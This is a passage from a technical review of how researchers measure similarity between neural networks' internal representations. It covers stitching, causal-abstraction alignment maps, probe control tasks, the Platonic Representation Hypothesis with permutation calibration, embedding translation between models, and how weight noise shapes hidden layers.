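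In the experiments described in the first section, CKA closely tracked the variance that a rotation and overall rescaling could explain. RSA tracked it almost as closely (R² = 0.912), and SVCCA less closely (0.650). Almudévar and Ortega suggest that SVCCA fits less well because it discards weak directions. SVCCA also ignores any stretching of the directions it keeps, so we would not expect it to closely track the variance a rotation explains. These fits are empirical, and Almudévar and Ortega describe the indices only as proxies for usable information.

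The most general maps fitted in the experiments were affine, so the results do not show how much a nonlinear map would raise the measured similarity or whether the increase would mean anything. The experiments covered 14 architectures but no transformers, and they compared convolutional networks only with other convolutional networks and fully connected networks only with other fully connected networks.

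### Are two good stitches enough?

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the correct answer beyond what the other provides. They prove that functional similarity requires a good stitch in both directions, assuming unrestricted stitching layers and later layers that make the best possible use of their own activations.

A good stitch in one direction can be trivial. A layer's input always stitches perfectly to its output, because the stitching layer can copy the original layer. The reverse stitch often fails because the layer has discarded information. In the experiments, many pairs stitched about equally well in both directions, but for many others the accuracy differed widely between directions.

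The paper also states the converse, that two perfect stitches guarantee functional similarity. But its proof shows only that the two representations allow equally good predictions, not that they contain the same information. Two good stitches are necessary for functional similarity but not sufficient. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each of two networks stores it with the wrong sign for a random 20% of inputs, independently of the other. Either network's representation can replace the other's with no loss of accuracy. But the two disagree on 32% of inputs, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so each adds information to the other. The best map between them explains only 13% of the variance.

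### Fitting any network to any algorithm

Research on causal abstraction, which asks whether a network implements a particular algorithm, provides the clearest warning about powerful maps. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two of four objects are the same.
2. Use an invertible alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these to the variable.
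3. Run the network on two inputs, replace the variable's coordinates in one run with those from the other, convert back to activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

Researchers usually train a rotation to serve as the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, some map passes this test perfectly for any algorithm and any network that together meet five conditions:

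- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, because no two inputs produce the same activations, the map can recover the input from the activations and put the values the algorithm uses into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, it can convert the result into activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output. None of this depends on how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove only that such a map exists. They describe it as a form of extreme overfitting and do not prove that anyone could learn it from limited data.

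In practice, they could often learn such a map. They first tested a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation ("same" or "different"). With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, and the maps matched the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps even when the network had random weights.

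The experiments also included Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduced two people, one of whom then gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps reached 100% even on randomly initialised models of every size, which the theorem does not cover because they cannot do the task.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, even before training, although the largest model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model.

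Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept a permissive definition but argue that a mapping is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. Their claim that multilayer nonlinear maps could not learn the required interventions in Sutter and colleagues' experiments is true of only one algorithm, whose variable was a copy of the first object. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50%.

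### From algorithms to other networks

The map g of k-order consistency must meet a stricter requirement than an alignment map. An alignment map only has to produce the right outputs, and the algorithm's variable may have just two values. The map g has to reproduce thousands of activations for each image, and it is fitted without using the target network's later layers. The Pythia results therefore do not show that g could match any two networks, and it clearly failed to match the two ResNet-34s in the previous section, where it left 78% of the variance unexplained. Its power is also limited because it has only two nonlinear layers and no offsets.

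One condition of the theorem, that different inputs have different activations, does carry over. Under this condition, an unrestricted map between networks can match the target exactly, because the source activations identify the input and the input determines the target. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this condition, if we ignore rounding. A larger K, offsets and wider hidden blocks would all bring g closer to a map that can match anything, so a high score would be weaker evidence that the networks had learned similar things.

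### New inputs and untrained networks

Scoring g on new images would expose memorisation, but the result also depends on how those images differ from the training images. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. A similar test for the bird classifiers would fit g on 150 species and score it on the other 50. If both sets contained the same species, g could score well by identifying each species and outputting its typical activations.

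Testing a map on new inputs cannot rule out that it reconstructs the image and recomputes the target. As a baseline, a researcher can fit the same kind of map from an untrained source network and compare its score with the trained source's. Kornblith and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks using CKA. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and both were much less similar to untrained networks.

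This baseline also offers a practical test of whether a map is too powerful. If the map does about as well from an untrained source as from a trained one, its score is not evidence that training made the networks alike. Liang and colleagues compared trained networks only with other trained networks. The baseline would be most useful for their VGG-16 results, where g explained 81% to 88% of the variance. We do not know how much it would have explained from an untrained source.

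A high baseline may mean that the target is simple rather than that the map is too powerful. For example, even a linear map from a random network may predict an early layer that detects edges and colours well. Comparing the baseline for a linear map with the one for g would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Control tasks

Researchers who train probes on language models face a similar problem, because a powerful probe can learn a task even when the model's activations contribute little to solving it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019; a different Liang led the work on k-order consistency) offers a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained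 the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
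| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the control task shows that the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost anything about individual words. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did little to prevent this. Using far fewer hidden units, less training data or the right penalty on weights helped.

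Recent papers still use control tasks. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to states from different points in a language model's reasoning. A state's position alone helps predict the labels, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

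Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A word's random tag depends only on the word, so any representation that identifies the word also determines the tag. Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in ELMo's second layer than in its first (31.4 and 26.0 with a linear probe), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that representations contain no information about random labels.

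To adapt the idea to k-order consistency, one could shuffle the target's rows, so that g has to predict the activations for some other image. Any variance g explained on the images used for fitting would then be due to memorisation. *Ordered V-information Growth* similarly subtracts the score for independent pairs from the score for real ones, but warns that this can underestimate the shared information when the family of maps is complex. In the extreme case, a map that memorises everything scores 1 on both kinds of pair, so the difference is zero even if the two networks are identical.

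Shuffling the targets cannot detect the map that reconstructs the image, because that map would fail on shuffled targets and succeed on real ones. A better control would be to use a layer of an untrained network as the target. If g predicted this random layer as well as the trained one, its success on the trained layer would be weak evidence of what the two trained networks have in common.

### Penalties and two-way maps

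Another remedy is to penalise complexity. The penalty on the gains in g does not reliably limit how much g can fit, because larger weights elsewhere can make up for smaller gains. Limiting the number of hidden units is more direct, and it worked well for Hewitt and Liang. In g, however, each hidden block is as wide as the source layer, so a wide source gets a more powerful map than a narrow one. A fair comparison of several sources would therefore require changing g to use the same hidden width for all of them.

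Sutter and colleagues also mention probes based on description length, which are scored on both their errors and the information needed to specify them. Every detail a map memorised would therefore worsen its score. But the researchers note that work on probes never settled how to weigh complexity against accuracy, and they offer no solution for alignment maps.

Fitting maps in both directions can expose a misleading result when one layer lacks information that the other retains. A powerful map might predict a classifier's last layer from an untrained network, but if the last layer retains little more than the class, no map can recover the untrained network's activations from it. The score in that direction would then be low. If both layers retain the whole image, however, an unrestricted map succeeds in both directions, so the two scores do not show that the map is too powerful.

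### Plotting similarity against capacity

A single similarity score does not show how much it depends on the power of the map. A researcher can fit maps of increasing capacity and plot how much variance each explains on new inputs. Both depth and width belong in the plot, because width can replace depth. For example, a linear map from ten independent signs explains none of the variance in their product, but one layer of ten ReLUs with offsets reproduces the product exactly, since it depends only on the sum of the signs.

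If the curve drops as capacity grows, the map has overfitted or trained poorly. This probably explains why, in the previous section, a small nonlinear network did slightly worse than an affine map at mapping between language models.

The Pythia results show why the whole curve of score against map capacity matters. With an eight-layer map, the score was almost perfect at every stage of training, so it could not be used to tell what the model had learned. Training changed how much capacity the map needed to reach that score. The same comparison between two networks would include a curve for an untrained source network. If two trained networks match well with a linear or shallow map, but the untrained source needs a much deeper one, the trained networks share more than the information in the images.

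The three components of k-order consistency cannot replace such a curve, because they come from a single fit. The estimates in the previous section suggest that the curve for VGG-16's last convolutional layer is almost flat, so the nonlinear layers add little. For AlexNet's fifth layer, the shape of the curve is unknown. Fitting K = 0, 1 and 2 separately, then repeating the fits from an untrained AlexNet, would show whether the nonlinear components reflect something the two networks learned.

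### The case for linear maps

Using only linear maps would avoid much of this trouble. A layer usually begins by applying a linear map to the previous layer's activations, so it can use linearly stored information immediately. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar argument in neuroscience, where researchers treat linear decodability as a rough guide to what other parts of the brain can easily read out. Linear maps also need less data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representation similarity by the error of linear maps in both directions, partly because a small sample is enough to estimate it well.

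The reply is that a network applies more nonlinear layers after its next linear step, and these can use information that no linear readout could recover, as the recurrent networks with onion representations do. If the aim is to find out what the rest of a network can use, a more natural limit would be a map with about as many nonlinear layers as remain in that network. This limit would vary by layer and might allow a very powerful map for an early layer.

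Even a linear map can fit any target once the source layer has as many units as there are inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear alignment maps can also find features that a model does not use. In their thought experiment, they add a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the two into one coordinate, and swapping that coordinate between sentences can then change "is" to "are" because of the subject's gender, although the model itself never connects gender with the verb's number. They found such features in real models in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A regression map between networks does not make these swaps, so the result does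 not directly undermine linear R², but it shows that restricting maps to linear ones does not guarantee that they reveal what a network uses.

In the Pythia experiments, linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely than nonlinear ones did, so Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view. They acknowledge that they cannot formally justify this preference. They also acknowledge that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these maps, like nonlinear ones, may have partly learned the task. Linear maps therefore need the same baselines and controls as nonlinear ones.

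## Do independently trained networks learn the same representation?

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights often look different when researchers compare them unit by unit, but much more alike after a linear map aligns them. For networks with different architectures or training data, researchers usually ask only whether both place the same inputs near each other, which is a looser standard. Reported similarity has increased as the standard has loosened.

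### Matching units and subspaces

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starts. All four reached about 58.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most. Some units had near-perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in the first convolutional layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave similar matches.

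A unit without a counterpart may still be a mixture of several units in the other network. Li and colleagues therefore fitted linear maps with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, such a map used an average of 4.7 units to predict each target unit, with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for a map that could use all 96 units. In the last three layers, even unpenalised maps predicted poorly. But a mild penalty lowered the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423, which suggests that the unpenalised fit had not found the best linear map. Bansal and colleagues later stitched networks together successfully at every depth they tried, so the poor fits are weak evidence that deep layers differ.

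*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu et al., 2018) defines exactly when a group of units in one network matches a group in another. The groups match if each unit's vector of activations over all the inputs, z, is within ε‖z‖ of some weighted sum of the other group's activation vectors. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with both whole layers and repeatedly deletes units that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce this closely, until no such units are left. The score is the share of units that remain.

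Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each VGG and ResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input or output sometimes scored higher, which the researchers attribute to the networks having the same inputs and correct answers.

The low scores partly reflect how strict the test is. A tolerance of ε allows up to ε² of a unit's squared activations to go unexplained. With ε = 0.5, the score is 1 if each layer explains 76% of every unit in the other, but 0 if each explains only 74%. For comparison, the 19% that Liang and colleagues could not reconstruct in VGG-16's last convolutional layer corresponds to an ε of 0.44. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether their networks learned different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure.

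Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argues that the measure is at fault because two networks can have identical outputs and no match in a hidden layer. The weights printed in Johnson's example do not give identical outputs, but the claim is correct, as another example shows. Let y, n and m be uncorrelated signals with equal variance. One network's hidden units compute y + n and y − n, and another's compute y + m and y − m. If the next layer averages the two units, both networks output y. The best linear prediction of any hidden unit from the other network explains only half its variance, so the largest match is empty for every ε below 0.71. Linear regression would give a more informative score of 0.5.

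Johnson also argues that the hidden layers in the example are equivalent because their activations span isomorphic spaces. For spaces like these, isomorphic only means having the same number of dimensions, so two layers of random numbers would also be equivalent by this criterion.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, better networks recover more of the world that produced them.

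To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used images with captions. Row i of one activation matrix holds the response to image i, and row i of the other holds the response to its caption. They then measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

score = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

N_X(i) is the set of k inputs whose activations in the first network are closest to those for input i, and N_Y(i) is the corresponding set for the second network. The score is 1 if each input has the same k neighbours in both networks. Unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs.

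Huh and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour measure after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They argue that CKA is too strict because it depends on the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. But the neighbour measure can be very lenient. Suppose 1,000 inputs form 500 tight pairs in a plane, and a second network keeps each pair together but moves the pairs to random positions. With k = 1, the neighbour score is still 1, while linear CKA falls almost to zero.

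Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were also more alike in which photographs they represented as similar. But 56 of the 78 were trained on special image collections, many of them synthetic, so the weaker networks may have differed partly because they were trained on different images.

The main experiment used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision networks. The highest score was only about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. A single pair of layers would share an average of 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise, or poor alignment.

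"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts some disagreement between the representations of vision and language models, because a caption omits much of what an image shows, and an image cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a test with captions of different lengths, more detailed captions gave higher alignment between the two kinds of model.

### Why larger models score higher

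Gröger and colleagues point out that a larger model can get a higher similarity score without its representation becoming more like those of other models. One reason is that plain CKA between unrelated layers rises with their width, measured in units per input, and the comparisons in the Platonic experiment had up to eight units per input. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on k and n but not on width.

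Depth matters as well. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers and reported the highest. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, and two 36-layer models offer 1,296. With more pairs, the highest score is likely to be higher even if none of the layers have anything in common. Gröger and colleagues show that for M pairs, the expected maximum is at most

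μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ limits how far scores vary around it and C is a constant. The growth is slow, and neighbouring layers give similar scores, which slows it further. However, deeper models are usually also wider, so the two effects add up.

### Calibration by permutation

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure what the same analysis would give if the two models had no relationship:

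1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model so that, for example, each image is paired with some other image's caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 200, to get 200 chance scores.
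5. Put T and the chance scores in order and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With 201 scores, τ is the 191st from the bottom.
6. Compute the calibrated score, max((T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

If the highest raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A perfect raw score of 1 remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. Shuffling preserves each model's width, depth and distribution of activations, so the threshold includes their effects. If the models are unrelated and the inputs are interchangeable, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. Inputs that come in groups, such as several frames from one video, would need a shuffle that keeps each group together.

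Step 3 has to include the search for the best pair of layers. In simulations with random activations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score still favoured deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Platonic experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between nearby inputs, showed no alignment after calibration.

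Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for shared neighbours is strong, since calibration hardly changed the result. The evidence against global convergence is weaker, because the correlation of 0.45 is above zero and the comparison included only three families of language models. They say that calibration can show whether there is evidence of convergence but cannot prove convergence.

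### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local and in ignoring exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these differences with a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores distances.

One way to compare two networks is to build a minimum spanning tree over the same inputs for each. The procedure goes through pairs of inputs from closest to most distant and links each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. A tree over n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of them that appear in both networks' trees.

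After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance on the same 1,024 images and captions. The scores generally rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

The tree captures less global structure than this suggests. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because the procedure reaches that link before any other link to the same input. These links make up more than half of the tree, which helps to explain the high correlation. In the earlier example of 500 tight pairs, scattering the pairs at random would destroy the large-scale arrangement but preserve 500 of the 999 links, so the score would still be about 0.5. Counting only the links that do not join nearest neighbours would test global convergence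 better.

You and colleagues also tested agreement on distances. They kept the same neighbours and tree links but gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale. Here τ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. The table shows how much of the average calibrated score remained.

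| Tolerance τ | Weight if lengths differ by 1% | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fell at almost the same rate, so what a measure compares seems to matter more than its scale. The two scales differed clearly only at stricter settings. At τ = 0.001, all 204 model pairs still had significant neighbour scores, but only 85.3% had significant tree scores. At τ = 0.0001, these shares fell to 89.7% and 40.2%. The pattern was similar for 143 pairs of video and text models.

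Some of the fall is unavoidable, because a smaller tolerance τ penalises the same difference more. The percentages in the table are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15 to 20% on average, assuming that small differences are more common than large ones and that calibration did not distort the ratios. That is far from total disagreement, but it may not be close agreement, since most distances are similar in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. The trend with model size is better evidence, and it weakened significantly at both scales as τ fell. Larger models are therefore more alike in which inputs they place together, but there is less evidence that they are more alike in exact distances.

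### More inputs and better captions

The studies by Huh, Gröger, You and their colleagues all used 1,024 images and captions for their main comparison of vision and language. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set to a million and found that the advantage of better language models became much weaker. In a small set, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be other animals, whereas in a set of a million, two networks have to agree on which ten of perhaps thousands of dogs are most similar to it. The original trend may therefore mostly reflect agreement on broad categories, which can also dominate CKA.

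*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models still follow the trend if the captions are clean and informative enough. Separately trained vision and language models could be more alike than models trained to align the two, but they remained much less alike than two models trained on the same kind of data.

### Translating between embedding models

A working map between two networks' representations is another kind of evidence that the representations are similar. Text-embedding models turn a passage into a single vector, and search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from one model's space to another's without using any passage that both models had embedded. An attacker could use this method to extract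 information from a stolen database of vectors.

The vec2vec method is nonlinear. Small neural networks convert each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Training rewards translations that a discriminator network cannot distinguish from real vectors. It also requires that a vector translated to the other model's space and back stay close to the original, and that inner products between translated vectors be typical of the target model.

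*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a linear map does at least as well on almost every pair of models. The method groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the two sets of clusters by comparing the similarities within each set. It repeats this 30 times, uses the results to roughly pair up passages, and fits a rotation with Procrustes. Further rounds of matching and fitting improve the map, which stays close to a rotation.

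The table shows how often the translated vector was closest to the correct passage out of 8,192.

| Direction | No translation | vec2vec (nonlinear) | mini-vec2vec (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| Stella to GTR | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

GTE and E5 needed no translation, probably because both started from the same language model, BERT. The other results are strong evidence of shared structure, because neither method is given correct pairs to memorise and both have to rely on similarities in how the models arrange their vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed the requirement on inner products, accuracy in translating from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to 0%.

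But an inaccurate map can still retrieve the right passage. After centring, the average cosine between Dar's translated vectors and the correct ones was 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the pair. Squaring these values shows that the maps explained only about 24 to 50% of the variance. Retrieval still succeeds if every other passage is farther away. Cosines can also be misleading when the vectors are not centred. In translation from GTR to GTE, a baseline that never found the right passage had an average cosine of 0.85, while vec2vec, which found it 93% of the time, had 0.87.

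The shared structure also has limits. In the translation directions where untranslated vectors had been useless on ordinary text, vec2vec found the right medical record 1 to 60% of the time; these records differ from the Wikipedia-based training text. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images and text together, succeeded 0 to 72% of the time. All of these models are trained to place passages with similar meanings close together, so their agreement is weak evidence about networks trained for other purposes.

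### Moving features between language models

Linear maps can also transfer individual features from one language model to another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) connects two models through their residual streams, the running vectors to which each layer adds its output. Linear probes trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model still worked after transfer to a 160-million-parameter one. A steering vector that makes Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language had a similar effect when transferred to the 9B version. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of separate features, needed further training after the transfer.

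These successes show that a linear map can align the directions that matter for particular tasks even if it predicts the rest of the activations poorly, so they do not show that the models share most of their features. The text used to fit the map also matters, as Armstrong and colleagues found with refusal directions.

Huh and colleagues also cite work in which a single linear projection let a language model describe images using a vision model's activations. This is weaker evidence of similarity if the projection was trained on captioning, because it could then learn to produce whatever activations lead to good captions, as with task-loss stitching.

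### When training determines the representation

In some cases, theory predicts that a linear map between two networks must exist. Language models and most classifiers choose an output y for an input x with probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the last hidden layer's representation and g(y) is the list of output weights for y. Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Comparing each output with a reference output y₀ removes the normalising constant:

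f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If both layers have D units, take D outputs whose weight differences are linearly independent in both networks. Put these differences in the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

The same invertible linear map therefore converts one representation into the other for every input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a general version of this result, called linear identifiability, in 2021. It supports using measures such as CCA that ignore all invertible linear changes, but only for the last hidden layer, because earlier layers can differ in other ways. The map may also stretch some directions, so the result does not guarantee that distances between representations are similar in the two networks.

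Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can have almost identical output distributions, by the usual measure (KL divergence), and still have dissimilar representations. Rare outputs help explain why. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference hardly affects the KL divergence. But the derivation uses the natural logarithms of these probabilities, which differ by 6.9.

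A stronger result holds for an idealised form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that the best representation then satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event in the world had exactly one image and one description, and each identified the event uniquely, these probabilities would be the same for images and text. Both networks would learn the same inner products, apart from the constant, so a rotation would be enough to convert one representation into the other. Real captions are not unique descriptions, which is one reason to expect less agreement in practice.

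*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for networks trained separately on different kinds of data. If the data depict the same world and the training pairs connect the same states of it, the solutions differ only by a rotation. Models that predict the next word do not train on such pairs, which may be why they align only partly with vision models, and mostly as they get larger. In the paper's experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision models than language models 660 times its size did.

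## Do similar representations mean similar computation?

Linear and higher-order maps can show how well one network's activations predict another's, but they don't account for the weights that produce those activations or later use them. Suppose two networks have the same hidden layer, (a, b), and one outputs a while the other outputs b. CKA, Procrustes, CCA and explained variance are all 1, whatever the order of the map, yet the outputs are unrelated. Two networks can also compute the same function with very different hidden layers.

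### Changing the hidden layer without changing the function

Braun and colleagues analyse networks with two linear layers, h = W₁x and y = W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function the same for any invertible matrix Q, because the output weights cancel the change to the hidden layer. But the inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs, h and h′, changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. Unless Q is a rotation or reflection, this moves some activations closer together or farther apart, which can lower RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores.

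CCA and linear regression avoid this problem, because they give two such layers a score of 1 for any Q. But a hidden layer can also carry information that the output weights ignore, and this does affect regression. Consider three networks that all receive (a, b) as input:

| Network | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a, b) | a |
| 2 | a | a |
| 3 | b | b |

Networks 1 and 2 compute the same function, but a map from 2 to 1 explains only half the variance. A map from 1 to 3 explains all of it, even though those two networks compute unrelated functions. A nonlinear map would give the same results, since nothing can recover b from a. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where R² was on average only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between networks with different ones. R² depended mainly on whether the layers carried information irrelevant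 to the task.

### Noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues then asked what could push a network towards a hidden layer that reflects its task. Low error on new data can't do this, because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noisy inputs can't either, because adding independent noise of variance σ² to every input raises the expected squared error by σ²‖W₂W₁‖², which is the same for every Q.

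Robustness to noise in the weights is different. If every weight has an independent random error of variance σ², the expected squared error rises by

σ² (m · average ‖h‖² + ‖W₂‖² · average ‖x‖²),

plus a term that is the same for every Q. Here m is the number of outputs. The table applies both formulas to three networks that receive (a, b) and output (a, b).

| Hidden layer | Readout weights | Extra error from input noise | Extra error from weight noise |
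|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 and 1 | 2σ² | 8σ² |
| (a, b) rotated by 45° | ±0.71 | 2σ² | 8σ² |
| (a, 0.1b) | 1 and 10 | 2σ² | 204σ² |

The third network is fragile because its readout multiplies the second hidden unit by 10, which also amplifies any errors in that unit's incoming weights. The first two have the lowest possible error under weight noise. Braun and colleagues prove that, in general, all the hidden layers that minimise this error are rotations or reflections of one another. The similarity of two inputs in the hidden layer then depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs. Two networks that fit the same data and minimise this error therefore have a CKA of 1.

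Minimising the size of the weights also determines the hidden layer up to a rotation. But the resulting representation depends on the statistics of the inputs as well as the outputs, so it can differ from the one that weight noise favours. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a CKA below 1 if, for example, one was trained to keep its weights small and the other was trained with weight noise.

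To test nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, although the output values could change.

They also made changes that keep the outputs for the training images the same, such as rescaling units, adding units that don't affect the output, and duplicating units while halving their outgoing weights. When they added noise to the weights, these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. The networks with duplicated units did better than the other two kinds because the units' errors partly averaged out. Input noise didn't make these three kinds lose accuracy faster than the originals, but it did harm networks with extra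 weights along input directions absent from the training images.

These results show which hidden layers are possible, but training may produce only some of them. The ReLU network started from small weights and learned a task-specific representation without added noise. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favour task-specific solutions, which would make similarity scores more informative in practice than in the worst case. They object to assuming this without evidence for the networks being compared.

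### Reorganising the units

Similarity measures that ignore rotation can also miss differences in what individual units do. In the layer (a, 0.1b), each unit carries one feature, and the two are uncorrelated. Rotating the layer by 45° gives the units (a + 0.1b)/√2 and (a − 0.1b)/√2, which both mix the two features and have a correlation of 0.98. CKA and Procrustes still give the original and rotated layers a similarity score of 1.

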